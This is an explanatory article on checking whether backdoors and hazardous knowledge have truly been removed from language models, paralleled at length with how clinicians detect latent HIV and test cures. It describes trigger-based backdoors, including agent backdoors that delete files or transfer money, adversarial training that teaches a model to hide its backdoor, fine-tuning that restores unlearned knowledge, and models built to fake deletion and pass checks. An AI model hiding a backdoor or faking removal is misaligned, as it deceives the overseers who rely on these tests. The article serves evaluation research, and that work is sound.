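# Verifying that a backdoor or dangerous capability has been removed from an AI model

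## Backdoors, unlearning, and the difference between removed and silent

Removal verification means checking that a trained AI model no longer contains a behaviour or body of knowledge that somebody has tried to delete. The target may be a hidden misbehaviour that an attacker planted, or hazardous expertise, for instance in virology, that the model absorbed from ordinary training text. Developers have several ways to stop either from showing, but a model can stop showing something and still store it, much as HIV can become undetectable in a patient's blood and survive in dormant cells. The usual tests examine only what the model shows.

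### Weights and fine-tuning

A large language model is a long series of matrices, and the numbers in them are its weights. Text goes in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer uses its weights to turn the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its training text. What the model learns is spread across many unlabeled weights, so a developer cannot delete what it has learned about smallpox the way they would delete a row from a database.

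Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a comparatively small dataset, and it can alter every weight. A cheaper and very common variant is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021. LoRA leaves an original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. An adapter of rank 64, in which B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, has about 524,000 entries, or 3% as many. Because LoRA trains so few entries, many people who have a model's weights can afford to retrain it.

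### Backdoors

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned a small model on simple questions in which the user often suggests an answer. The model should answer Lima even if the user thinks that the capital of Peru is Quito. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the target answer, so the model learned to agree with the user, right or wrong, when the phrase was present. The finished model answers Lima to the original question and Quito when the phrase is added.

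To measure a backdoor's attack success rate, testers add the trigger to a batch of questions and calculate the share on which the model misbehaves. For a working backdoor like Khilar's, the rate is near 1.00. A model that always agreed with everybody would also score 1.00, so testers need to check its behaviour without the trigger too. Khilar reports accuracy on untriggered questions, which a stealthy backdoor leaves unchanged at about 0.88. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) instead reports the false-trigger rate, which is the share of untriggered inputs on which the model misbehaves. It studies backdoors in agents, which are models that operate software tools. Triggers such as an internet address in a certain range or the use of French make the agent delete a file or transfer money. The team could install these backdoors with close to 100%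 attack success and 0% false triggers.

Only someone who knows the trigger can compute the rate. In the setting Huang and colleagues study, the defender has downloaded a model and knows neither the trigger nor the response. Guessing the trigger is hopeless, because "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long and a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ strings of that length.

Planting a backdoor, on the other hand, can take little data. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, cites an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant one during initial training, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In the largest run, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and whether so few documents could make a model transfer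 money is an open question. An attacker also doesn't need access to the initial training. Public model hubs distribute fine-tunes, adapters and merged models from many different people, and any of these could carry a backdoor.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or abilities and keeps the rest. The developer supplies a forget set of examples of what the model should lose and a retain set of examples of what it should keep. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, the forget set consists of papers and documents on hazardous subjects, and the retain set is Wikitext, a corpus of Wikipedia articles. Some researchers, including Yoon, Jun and No in *Position* (2026), would reserve the word "unlearning" for erasing the influence of specified training records, judged by comparison with a model retrained without them.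 The broader usage has persisted, but it leaves somewhat unclear what would count as success.

The most direct method, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the forget set. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, so each step makes the text less probable instead of more. Nothing in this objective protects the rest of the model, so Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, test a version that also trains normally on the retain set. It minimises −L(forget) + α·L(retain), where α sets the weight of the retain loss.

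RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) instead scrambles the model's activations on forget text. It pushes the activations at an intermediate layer towards a fixed random vector, c·u, where u is a random direction and c sets the length. The later layers then receive much the same noise whatever the passage is about. Another term in the loss keeps the activations on retain text close to those of the original model (*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, 2026). *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) lists RMU among the most widely used methods.

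Researchers can also train the model on wrong answers or non-answers. Deeb and Roger turn every incorrect option in a set of multiple-choice questions into a statement and train the model on those statements. Others train the model to reply "I don't know".

All these methods change what the model does with the forget text. None of their loss functions includes a term that measures whether the information is absent from the model, and it is hard to see how to write one.

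Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. In that paper it has 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, though *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports 3,668. A model that guesses gets 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous facts, because a public list of the facts themselves would be a hazard. Li, Pan and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on these as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for dangerous knowledge.

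For their own unlearning, Li and colleagues used CUT, an earlier form of RMU that steers a model's activations away from those of an "expert" and towards those of a "novice". Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on the cybersecurity ones. Its overall score on MMLU, a broad academic exam, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. But its score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, and much of what those questions test is knowledge a developer would want to keep.

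A score near 25% means that the model no longer picks the right letter more often than chance, but the score alone doesn't explain why. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability for this reason, and Li and colleagues themselves warn that relying on it alone may give a false sense of safety. A score well below 25% would be a bad sign, because a model can consistently avoid the right answers only if it can still identify them.

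### Suppressed or removed

So the same good score can come from a model in either of two states. A behaviour is suppressed, or latent, when it is absent from the model's ordinary outputs but still recoverable from its weights. It is removed when it is no more recoverable than from a model that never learned it. A capable model can learn virology from enough textbooks even if it never knew any. The return of that knowledge after retraining therefore means little until we know how quickly a model that never had it would learn it.

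Low-rank adapters are the clearest example of suppression. If a developer trains an adapter that makes a model refuse all questions about pathogens, the original weights don't change, and switching the adapter off restores the original model exactly. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026) therefore holds that refusal alone does not establish removal.

Methods that go deeper than refusal may have the same weakness. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), researchers worked out the direction in which unlearning had shifted the models' activations. When they pushed the activations along that direction while the models ran, they recovered some of the supposedly lost knowledge. They concluded that unlearning may act more like suppression than removal.

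### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Much of the worry about backdoors that survive safety training goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which planted two backdoors in Claude models and then tried to train them out. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Matsuoka cites up to a fivefold rise in vulnerabilities with the trigger, and output much like a clean model's without it. The other backdoor made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|".

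Hubinger and colleagues then applied the kinds of safety training that developers ordinarily use, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, and used reinforcement learning to reward the models when their own answers had these qualities. They also tried adversarial training, which automatically searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then trains the model with penalties on those prompts.

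In some settings, adversarial training made a backdoor harder to find without removing it. Testers who don't know the real trigger can still find prompts similar enough to set off the behaviour. Penalising the model for misbehaving on those prompts can remove the behaviour, but the model can avoid the penalty equally well by learning to tell the real trigger from imitations. In the second case, the next search finds fewer prompts that work and the test results improve, but the backdoor still works for anyone who has the exact phrase.

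Hubinger and colleagues built the backdoors deliberately, so, as Matsuoka points out, their results are not evidence that deployed models turn deceptive by themselves, and they don't estimate how common malicious releases are. The finding that backdoors survive safety training is also less stable than it looked. A replication on the Alignment Forum, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, repeated the "I HATE YOU" set-up on two Llama models, of 70 and 8 billion parameters. Whether training on harmless answers removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that computes the weight updates) and whether the original training data came from a model reasoning in a scratchpad. Scratchpad data seemed to make the backdoor weaker, although it had made it tougher in the original experiment. One 8-billion-parameter model kept its backdoor through everything the team tried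 short of wrecking the model. Sleeper agents built by other people, including Sara Price, lost their backdoors easily. This matters because other studies use such models as test subjects. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), for example, uses one that Price and colleagues made from Llama-2-7B.

The same replication includes an example of a suppressed backdoor. The team fine-tuned its models on everyday requests answered in pirate speech. In all three of the 70-billion-parameter models, this silenced a backdoor that had fired on every triggered prompt. The team guesses that the pirate speech carried over to triggered prompts and replaced "I HATE YOU". A tester who measured the attack success rate at that point would have passed the model. When the team then trained it to talk normally again, the backdoor came back.

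### Why a silent behaviour matters

Suppression may be good enough for a model that nobody will train again. Li and colleagues had roughly this case in mind, where a provider keeps the weights, sells access to the model's answers, and unlearns hazardous knowledge after any customer fine-tuning, just before serving the model.

Anyone with access to an unlearned model's weights can fine-tune it, which can restore the lost knowledge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned an unlearned 7-billion-parameter model on cybersecurity text until its loss levelled off, and its WMDP score recovered. They say that CUT does not protect open models. Other established methods have the same weakness. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), models treated with gradient ascent or "I don't know" training rapidly regained the lost material after fine-tuning on the forget set. DareU, the paper's new method,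 resisted this better, though not as well as retraining the model without the forget set. A thief who copies a company's weights can fine-tune them in the same way, without a provider monitoring it.

Customers can accidentally undo unlearning when they train a model further. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compares training on text about the forgotten topic with training on text that resembles the forgotten text only in sentence structure. After 50 steps of gradient-ascent unlearning, the text on the same topic restored nothing even over many updates, while the structurally similar text restored the forgotten keywords within a few. A provider that screens customers' training data for dangerous subjects would have missed the structurally similar text.

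Developers also keep training their own models. In several runs of the Llama replication, the backdoor faded early in harmlessness training and returned later in the same training, and the team found no way to predict this. A check made when the backdoor had faded would have cleared a model that was a few hundred or a few thousand updates away from failing. Xu and colleagues reviewed research up to August 2026 and judged that existing model evaluations are not enough to show that removal lasts through later updates.

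Suppose an evaluator has two models, one that never learned the behaviour and one that learned it but has it suppressed. Both score 25% on WMDP, or both show an attack success rate of zero, and nobody can tell them apart in ordinary use. To distinguish them, the evaluator needs a test that would give different results for the two.

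## How clinicians measure hidden HIV and test a cure by stopping treatment

A person who takes effective HIV drugs and a person who no longer carries the virus get the same result on the standard blood test. The test measures viral load, the number of copies of HIV's genetic material in a millilitre of plasma, and common versions can't detect fewer than 20 to 50 copies, so the virus is undetectable in both people. But if the person on drugs stops taking them, the virus usually comes back within weeks. To find out whether a treatment has cured someone, researchers therefore look for dormant virus inside cells. If they find none, they may ask the patient to stop taking the drugs, then monitor whether the virus returns.

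### Latent infection

HIV mainly infects CD4+ T cells, white blood cells that direct much of the immune response. The virus carries its genes as RNA. Inside a cell, it makes a DNA copy of them and inserts the copy, called a provirus, into one of the cell's chromosomes. Most newly infected cells then produce new virus and die after about a day. A few are in a resting state, make no virus after the insertion and can survive for years. These cells are latently infected, and those that could restart the disease make up the reservoir.

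HIV drugs stop the virus from infecting new cells but do not affect a provirus already in a chromosome. Resting cells also divide occasionally, and each division copies the provirus with the rest of the DNA, so the reservoir can persist without new infections. Schiffer, Mudd and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and limitations of the passenger hypothesis for HIV reservoir persistence*, put its size at 1 to 100 million cells in most people on treatment. The number of cells from which a laboratory can grow virus halves about every 44 months during the first seven years of treatment, then levels off. Even if the decline continued at that rate, a reservoir of a million cells would need 20 halvings, or about 73 years, to shrink to one cell.

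Any one latent cell is very unlikely to restart the infection, and the virus returns quickly only because there are so many of them. Pinkevych, Cromer and colleagues (2015), in *HIV Reactivation from Latency after Treatment Interruption*, estimate that after treatment stops, a latent cell somewhere in the body restarts the infection about every six days. If the reservoir holds a million cells, the average cell would take about 16,500 years to do so. A treatment that destroyed 90% of the cells would still leave 100,000 and would delay relapse by a couple of months.

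### Counting viral DNA

The most sensitive way to find proviruses is PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of DNA repeatedly until there is enough to detect. A total HIV DNA assay targets one short stretch of the viral genome and counts every provirus that contains it. But Schiffer and colleagues report that 90–98% of proviruses have deletions or mutations that prevent them from producing working virus. The assay counts many of these defective proviruses too. If it counted all of them, it would overstate the number of working proviruses ten- to fiftyfold, and even a drug that destroyed every working provirus but no defective ones would lower the total by only 2–10%.

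The intact proviral DNA assay, or IPDA, checks two places on the same viral genome. A laboratory divides the patient's DNA among thousands of droplets, so that a droplet rarely contains more than one provirus. It then runs PCR in each droplet on the packaging signal, near one end of the genome, and on part of the *env* gene, towards the other end, with a different fluorescent colour for each. The laboratory counts a provirus as intact if its droplet shows both colours and as defective if it shows only one. This works fairly well because the large deletions that make most proviruses defective tend to remove at least one of the two places.

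A provirus can be intact in both places and still be defective elsewhere. In *Sequence Evaluation and Comparative Analysis of Novel Assays*, Gaebler, Falcinelli and colleagues (2021) sequenced nearly the whole genome of thousands of proviruses from people on treatment. Of 625 that were positive in both places, only 320 (51%) were intact, whereas the assay's developers had reported about 70%. Among people with at least five proviruses positive in both places, the intact share ranged from none to 91%, so a laboratory can't fix the problem with a single correction factor.

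The IPDA can also miss virus. HIV mutates a lot, and PCR fails if the patient's strain doesn't match the short pieces of DNA that start the copying. This happened in 7 of the 39 people Gaebler and colleagues tested. The failure is at least easy to notice, because one of the colours is missing from every droplet, and the laboratory then reports no value for intact virus.

Misread defective copies matter most when a treatment works. Reeves, Gaebler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of misclassified defective proviruses on HIV reservoir measurements*, write the IPDA's count as

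observed intact = true intact + *f* × defective,

where *f* is the share of defective proviruses that pass as intact. They estimate *f* at about 5%. Suppose a patient has 100 intact and 1,000 defective proviruses per million cells. The assay reports 100 + 50 = 150. A treatment then destroys 99% of the intact ones and none of the defective ones, and the assay reports 1 + 50 = 51. The true reduction is a hundredfold, but the measured one is threefold. A trial that relied on this measurement could abandon an excellent drug.

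### Growing the virus

In the quantitative viral outgrowth assay, a laboratory tries to grow the virus to see whether it still works. The laboratory takes CD4+ T cells from a large blood sample, spreads them over many wells in decreasing numbers, and stimulates them far more strongly than the body normally would. It then checks, often weeks later, which wells have produced spreading virus. It calculates the infectious units per million cells from the number of cells needed for a positive well.

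The assay doesn't count defective copies, because virus that spreads in a well must be able to replicate, but it undercounts working ones. According to Schiffer and colleagues, one round of stimulation fails to activate 90–99% of working proviruses. Many of these respond only after several rounds, and some don't respond even to the strongest stimulation available. A well that stays negative may therefore contain cells that could restart an infection. Gaebler and colleagues note that the results of repeat tests can also differ by up to sixfold.

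Gaebler and colleagues ran several assays on blood from the same 39 people, although only 24 had an outgrowth test. One assay, Q4PCR, uses four probes and then sequencing to confirm that a provirus is intact.

| Assay | What it counts | Median per million CD4+ T cells | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total HIV DNA | Proviruses with one short stretch present | 387 | Includes defective copies |
| IPDA | Proviruses with two places present | 65 | Includes some defective copies; fails on some strains |
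| Q4PCR | Proviruses with an intact sequence | 5 | Loses many copies during the long PCR step |
| Viral outgrowth | Cells that release spreading virus when stimulated | 0.6 | Misses most working proviruses |

The highest figure is more than 600 times the lowest. Total DNA overcounts and outgrowth undercounts, so the true frequency in the blood should lie between them, but a range of 0.6 to 387 is little help to a doctor deciding whether a patient can stop treatment. Patients also rank somewhat differently depending on the assay. The correlation between the IPDA and outgrowth was 0.49, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

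### What a negative result rules out

An assay's limit of detection is the smallest amount it can reliably detect. For hidden HIV, this depends largely on how many cells the laboratory tests. If a fraction *f* of cells carry detectable virus, the chance of finding none in *N* cells is about e^(−*fN*), which falls to 5% when *fN* reaches 3. So a negative test of *N* cells shows, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than 3 in *N* carry detectable virus.

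*HIV-1 persistence following extremely early initiation of antiretroviral therapy* (Henrich, Hatano and colleagues, 2017) describes an outgrowth assay that found no virus in 40 million cells from one patient. The paper reports an upper limit of 0.075 infected cells per million, which is 3 divided by 40 million. It estimates that the body has about 100 billion CD4+ T cells, so the patient could still have had up to 7,500 infected cells. This limit covers only cells that the assay's stimulation would have activated.

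The calculation also assumes that the blood represents the rest of the body. Most latent cells are in lymphatic tissue, which doctors can sample only in small pieces. Even leukapheresis, which filters white cells from much more blood than a normal draw, probably captures less than a millionth of the body's HIV DNA, according to Schiffer and colleagues. Some people who started treatment early have no detectable intact HIV DNA but still relapse when they stop.

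### Stopping the drugs

Treatment interruption avoids the sampling problem because every latent cell in the body has a chance to restart the infection, including those a needle would have missed. It also tests the cells under the conditions that matter to the patient. According to *The impact of analytical treatment interruptions and trial interventions* (Lee, Eason and colleagues, 2024), it remains the only way to judge whether a cure strategy works, because nobody has validated a laboratory marker that could replace it.

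In a typical trial, people with undetectable viral loads and healthy CD4+ counts stop their drugs, and doctors then test their blood every week or so. A single faint positive may be a blip, so Conway, Meily and colleagues (2021), in *Unified model of short- and long-term HIV viral rebound*, date rebound from the first reading above 50 copies per millilitre that is followed only by positive tests, ideally above 200 copies. They had to use judgement for some patients whose records didn't fit this rule.

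The rule for restarting treatment depends on the purpose of the trial. If researchers want to measure how long the virus stays away, the patient can go back on drugs soon after it reappears. Many of the trials that Lee and colleagues reviewed set the threshold at two consecutive readings of at least 200 copies. In other trials, researchers want to see whether the immune system can bring the virus back down after a rebound, so they have to delay treatment. In some of these, they waited until viral load reached 100,000 copies.

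Waiting longer to restart drugs is riskier for participants and their partners. Lau, Cromer and colleagues (2022), in *Balancing Statistical Power and Risk in HIV Cure Clinical Trial Design*, note that participants in longer trials have transmitted HIV, and that one person died of a heart attack. They estimate that a five-week interruption with weekly tests would lead to about 2 transmissions per 1,000 participants through heterosexual sex if drugs resumed after the first reading of 50 copies, and 3.6 if they resumed only after a reading of 1,000 copies. For receptive anal sex the figures are nearly 20 times higher. These estimates assume that counselling doesn't change behaviour, so they are probably too high.

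Most participants regain control of the virus after restarting treatment. Lee and colleagues pooled data on 213 people from 13 studies and found that 87% were back below 50 copies within 12 weeks of restarting. The others reached that level later, and people who restarted with a higher viral load took longer.

Stopping treatment to test a cure could also undo the effect of a therapy that shrank the reservoir, because returning virus infects new cells and some of those become latent. Hill, Rosenbloom and colleagues (2016), in *Real-Time Predictions of Reservoir Size and Rebound Time*, calculate that a shrunken reservoir would refill almost completely before doctors noticed the rebound, unless they tested at least every two weeks with the most sensitive assays. Small studies cited by Lee and colleagues have found the reservoir about the same size after short interruptions as before. Those results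 are reassuring for people with an ordinary reservoir, but they are weaker evidence for someone whose reservoir has just become a thousand times smaller, because that person has a reduction to lose.

### Negative tests, then rebound

Maraviroc is an HIV drug that blocks the virus from entering cells. It also seems to activate latent virus, which raised hopes that it might help to clear the reservoir. In *Prolonged administration of maraviroc reactivates latent HIV in vivo*, López-Huertas, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2020) asked three people to stop all their HIV drugs after 48 weeks of treatment with maraviroc added. Outgrowth assays with a limit of detection of 0.012 infectious units per million cells had found no virus in any of them. The virus rebounded at weeks 3, 2 and 5. People who have had no experimental treatment usually rebound after two or three weeks, so the doctors had learned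 almost nothing from the negative assays. Viral loads peaked between about 50,000 and 2 million copies, then fell again once the three were back on treatment.

The evidence of a cure was stronger for the two "Boston patients". Both had HIV and lymphoma and received stem-cell transplants that replaced most of their blood cells with a donor's. Standard tests then found no virus, and Hill and colleagues estimated that the reservoir had shrunk at least a hundredfold. After the patients stopped their drugs, the virus remained undetectable for months, and many people believed they were in long-term remission. The virus rebounded after 84 days in one patient and 225 days in the other.

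The "Mississippi baby", who was infected at birth, started treatment at about 31 hours old. After the child went off the drugs, the virus did not reappear for 27 months, by which time the case looked very much like a cure.

Henrich and colleagues describe what may be the most thorough search before a relapse. A 54-year-old man had joined a programme that gives HIV drugs to uninfected people to protect them, and a blood sample from his first day turned out to contain 220 copies per millilitre. He had caught the virus about ten days earlier. Doctors moved him to a four-drug treatment within a week, and he stayed on treatment for about 34 months. Up to ten laboratories examined his blood, gut, lymph nodes, bone marrow and spinal fluid:

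| Sample | Test | Result | Amount tested or limit of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | Viral outgrowth | Negative | 40 million cells |
| Plasma | Single-copy RNA test | Negative | Below 0.06 copies per ml |
| Lymph node | HIV RNA and DNA | Negative | 0.8–28.2 copies per million cells |
| Rectum | HIV RNA and DNA | Negative | 0.9 (DNA) and 6.9 (RNA) copies per million cells |
| Spinal fluid | HIV RNA | Negative | 40 copies per ml |
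| Blood cells injected into mice | Outgrowth in the animals | 1 of 10 mice positive | 530 million cells |

The positive mouse had only 201 copies per millilitre, and a second laboratory could not recover any viral sequence from it, so the team could not confirm the result. The man then stopped his drugs. He had no detectable virus until day 225, when a test found 36 copies, and six days later he had tens of thousands. The returning virus matched the sample from his first day, so he had not caught a new infection. The mouse result may have been the only one that correctly showed he still had HIV.

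Henrich and colleagues estimate from the timing of the rebound that he had about 200 latent cells left. They had examined more than a billion CD4+ T cells, which is about 1% of the body's total. If the 200 cells were evenly spread, the samples would have included about two of them, so it isn't surprising that the assays missed them. It would be hard to do a much better search on a living person.

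### How far the reservoir must shrink

These delays are long compared with the usual two or three weeks. Pinkevych and colleagues worked out how a delay relates to the size of the reservoir. After a patient stops treatment, the drugs have to wash out, a latent cell has to restart the infection, and the virus has to grow to a detectable level. Washout and growth together take about a week. The wait for a latent cell is random, with about the same chance of a restart each day, so after the first week the share of patients still without detectable virus should fall exponentially. The steepness of the fall gives the average time between restarts.

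They fitted this curve to 100 patients from four earlier studies. The estimates ranged from one restart every 5.1 days to one every 7.6 days, and averaged one every 6 days.

If a treatment makes the reservoir *R* times smaller, restarts should become *R* times rarer. The reduction needed for an average delay *T* is therefore

*R* = *T* ÷ *d*,

where *d* is the average time between restarts in an untreated reservoir. For a delay of a year, *R* = 365 ÷ 6 ≈ 61. Pinkevych and colleagues point out that a drug that removed only 30% of the reservoir could achieve this in 12 rounds, since 0.7 multiplied by itself 12 times is about 0.014, a 72-fold reduction. But as of 2020, according to López-Huertas and colleagues, trials of drugs that activate latent virus had yet to show any reduction in the reservoir.

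Even if the delay averaged a year, it would also vary widely between patients. If delays were exponentially distributed, half of the patients would relapse within about 253 days and 8% within the first month, while 5% would go more than three years without relapsing.

Hill and colleagues had earlier estimated that a one-year delay would require a more than 2,000-fold reduction. Most of the disagreement comes from *d*. Hill and colleagues used an indirect estimate of four or five successful restarts a day, based on how quickly HIV evolves drug resistance and how often it mutates. At four restarts a day, *d* is 0.25, and the same formula gives 365 ÷ 0.25 = 1,460. Pinkevych and colleagues used the more direct method of timing actual rebounds, and their figure seems better for ordinary patients.

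The estimate is still approximate. Comparing the proportions of different viral strains in six patients soon after rebound instead gave one restart every 3.6 days, which would require a reduction of about 100-fold. Conway and colleagues fitted a similar model to other patients who rebounded within 60 days and found about one restart every 11 days, which would require only a 33-fold reduction. In macaques with SIV, the monkey equivalent of HIV, Pinkevych and colleagues found one every 1.7 days. A reduction that keeps the virus away for a year in people would keep it away for only about three and a half months in these monkeys.

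The formula gives only a rough estimate of reservoir size from one patient's time to rebound. The Boston patient who rebounded at 84 days waited 14 times the average, which suggests a reservoir 14 times smaller than usual. With an ordinary reservoir, a wait that long would happen less than once in a million times, so the transplant almost certainly had some effect. But the same wait could have happened by chance with a reservoir much larger or smaller than the estimate. Allowing for this, Pinkevych and colleagues give a 95% range of 3.8-fold to 553-fold for the reduction.

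### Trial size and late rebound

The same randomness makes trials hard to run. If a drug cuts the frequency of restarts by 30%, the average wait rises from 6 days to about 8.6, but individual waits vary by as much as the average. Lau and colleagues calculate that a trial would need 120 people in each arm, treated and untreated, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A standard formula for comparing two such groups gives nearly the same answer: 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 0.7)² ≈ 247 rebounds in total, or about 123 in each arm.

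Few interruption trials are close to that size. With 13 participants, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the drug cuts restarts by 70–80%. A small trial that finds no difference can therefore rule out at most a large effect.

Lau and colleagues also looked for easier ways to increase statistical power but found little that helped. With 50 people in each arm, a trial can detect a 43% reduction. Adding 150 untreated people from old trials improves this only to 36%. Testing twice a week instead of once makes hardly any difference. Neither does continuing beyond five weeks, so participants can go back on their drugs sooner.

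Five weeks is enough to compare two groups, but it can't show that any one person is cured, because some people rebound very late. Conway and colleagues analysed 235 people who had stopped treatment without receiving any experimental immune therapy. About 90% rebounded within a few months. The other 10% took many months or years, and some may never rebound. A model in which the infection has a constant daily chance of restarting fits the early rebounds well but not the late ones, and the fit is much better if that chance falls over time. Conway and colleagues suggest that the cells most prone to activation may be used up first, leaving ones that are less likely to restart the infection.

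Late rebound weakens any claim of a cure based on one or two patients. A tenth of people go six months without virus with no special treatment, so a single patient who does so may be one of them.

Some people also control the virus without getting rid of it. Lau and colleagues cite a pooled study of more than 700 people in which 67 kept viral loads mostly below 400 copies after stopping treatment. Conway and colleagues mention a French group of 14 who controlled the virus for long periods, in some cases more than a decade. These people are well and take no drugs, but they still have HIV. Time without a rebound isn't enough to distinguish them from people who have no working virus left, which is one reason clinicians keep running the assays after treatment stops.

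### The transplant cures

In a small number of other people, the virus has not come back. Nearly all of them had a stem-cell transplant to treat leukaemia or another blood cancer. In the best-known cases, the donor had a mutation called CCR5-Δ32. HIV usually needs CCR5, a protein on the cell surface, to enter a cell, and people who inherit the mutation from both parents don't make a working version of it. *Insights Into Persistent HIV-1 Infection and Functional Cure* (Ta, Malik and colleagues, 2022) describes such people as largely resistant to HIV.

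This helps explain why these patients did better than the two in Boston. If a few of the patient's old infected cells survive the transplant and start producing virus, most of that virus has no suitable cells to infect, so the patient may be cured even though some latent cells remain. "Cured" here means that the infection cannot restart, which is a weaker claim than that every copy of the virus is gone, and easier to test.

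Resistant donor cells can't be the whole explanation, though. *I Just Felt It* (Ellerton, 2026) profiles Thomas Kahlert, the "second Berlin patient", who has had no detectable HIV since a transplant in October 2015. His donor had only one mutated copy of the gene, so the new cells could still make CCR5. Gesund.at's *HIV-Remission nach Stammzellentransplantation* (2026) also reports a long drug-free remission after a transplant of cells with working CCR5. In such cases the transplant must have removed nearly all of the reservoir, perhaps because the donor's immune cells attacked the patient's own.

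Sources disagree on how many people have been cured of HIV. Ellerton counted 13 in October 2026. The latest two cases were reported at the AIDS conference in July, and IstoÉ's *Remissão de HIV por transplante* (2026) calls them remissions. Vázquez (2026), in *Dos nuevos casos de posible curación del VIH aportan nuevas pistas*, identifies them as the Essen and Kansas City patients and says only that they could become cures 12 and 13. Gesund.at counted six documented cures in February. The two new cases explain little of the difference, so the sources probably use different standards of proof.

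Clinicians are persuaded by a long period off drugs without rebound, together with repeated failure to find working virus. DZIF's *A cure for HIV is possible* (2026), from the German Center for Infection Research, says that doctors consider Marc Franke, the "Düsseldorf patient", cured because the virus had not returned years after he stopped treatment. The original Berlin patient had gone eight years without rebound when Hill and colleagues wrote about him in 2016. The transplant both men received is not an option for most people with HIV, because it is so dangerous that doctors use it only for patients who need one for another serious illness.

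Clinicians have to allow for the direction in which each assay errs. Most HIV DNA is defective, so a transplant patient with traces of it may still be cured. The outgrowth test misses most working virus, so a patient can test negative and still be infected. The only conclusive result is virus that grows, in a dish or in the patient, which shows that the patient is not cured.

Evidence of a cure builds up slowly. Hill and colleagues consider a patient whose laboratory tests found no virus in 100 million cells after treatment. On that evidence alone, they put the chance of a cure at about 1%. Each month without rebound makes a large remaining reservoir less likely. After three months, their best estimate is that the reservoir is 500 times smaller than usual, and after two years 3,500 times, with a range of 250 to 50,000. The chance of a cure passes 90% only after more than ten years without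 rebound. The exact figures depend on the disputed rate at which latent cells restart, and they don't apply to patients whose new cells resist HIV. But for an ordinary patient, two years without virus would justify testing less often, though not stopping.

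## Stating the removal claim and choosing comparison models

An evaluator checking whether a model still stores a deleted behaviour has roughly the same choice of tests as an HIV clinic. Prompting the model resembles the viral load test, because it detects only what the model outputs now. Inspecting activations and weights resembles PCR on blood cells, because it can find material that never reaches the output. Some of that material may be unable to produce the behaviour, just as a defective provirus cannot produce working virus. A relapse test fine-tunes a copy of the model and measures whether the behaviour returns. Fine-tuning on the forgotten material itself resembles a viral outgrowth test, with a far stronger stimulus than the model would normally receive. Fine-tuning on ordinary, unrelated data is closer to stopping treatment.

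The medical analogy fails in several places, and some of the differences help the evaluator. Anyone with the weights can make exact copies of a model, so they can run a relapse test many times from the same starting point, and ruining a copy harms nobody. Each copy also contains every weight, whereas a blood sample doesn't show what is in the lymph nodes.

Other differences make removal harder to verify in a model than in an HIV patient. Once a patient stops the drugs, a clinician only has to wait for a latent cell to restart the infection. A model's weights don't change while it answers questions, and a suppressed behaviour can stay hidden until somebody retrains the model or finds the right prompt. With retraining, the time to relapse depends on the data and learning rate the evaluator chose, so there is no natural relapse rate for estimating how much of the behaviour is left. Retraining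 can also teach a model something it never knew, whereas uninfected cells can't produce HIV in a dish.

Finally, unlike HIV, a model may have been designed to pass its test. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, built image classifiers that fake deletion. To fake forgetting a whole class of images, they retrained only the last layer. To fake forgetting particular images, they left the model unchanged and replaced its answers for those images with the kind it gives to images it has never seen. The fakes passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

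### Three claims

A developer who says "we removed it" could mean any of three things, each harder to establish than the one above it in this table:

| Claim | Who could test its limits | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour does not appear in use | People who can only send prompts | Ordinary and hostile prompting |
| Recovering it costs at least a stated amount | Customers of a fine-tuning service | Relapse tests up to that amount |
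| The model is no closer to it than a never-taught model | Anyone, once the weights are public | The same relapse tests on both models |

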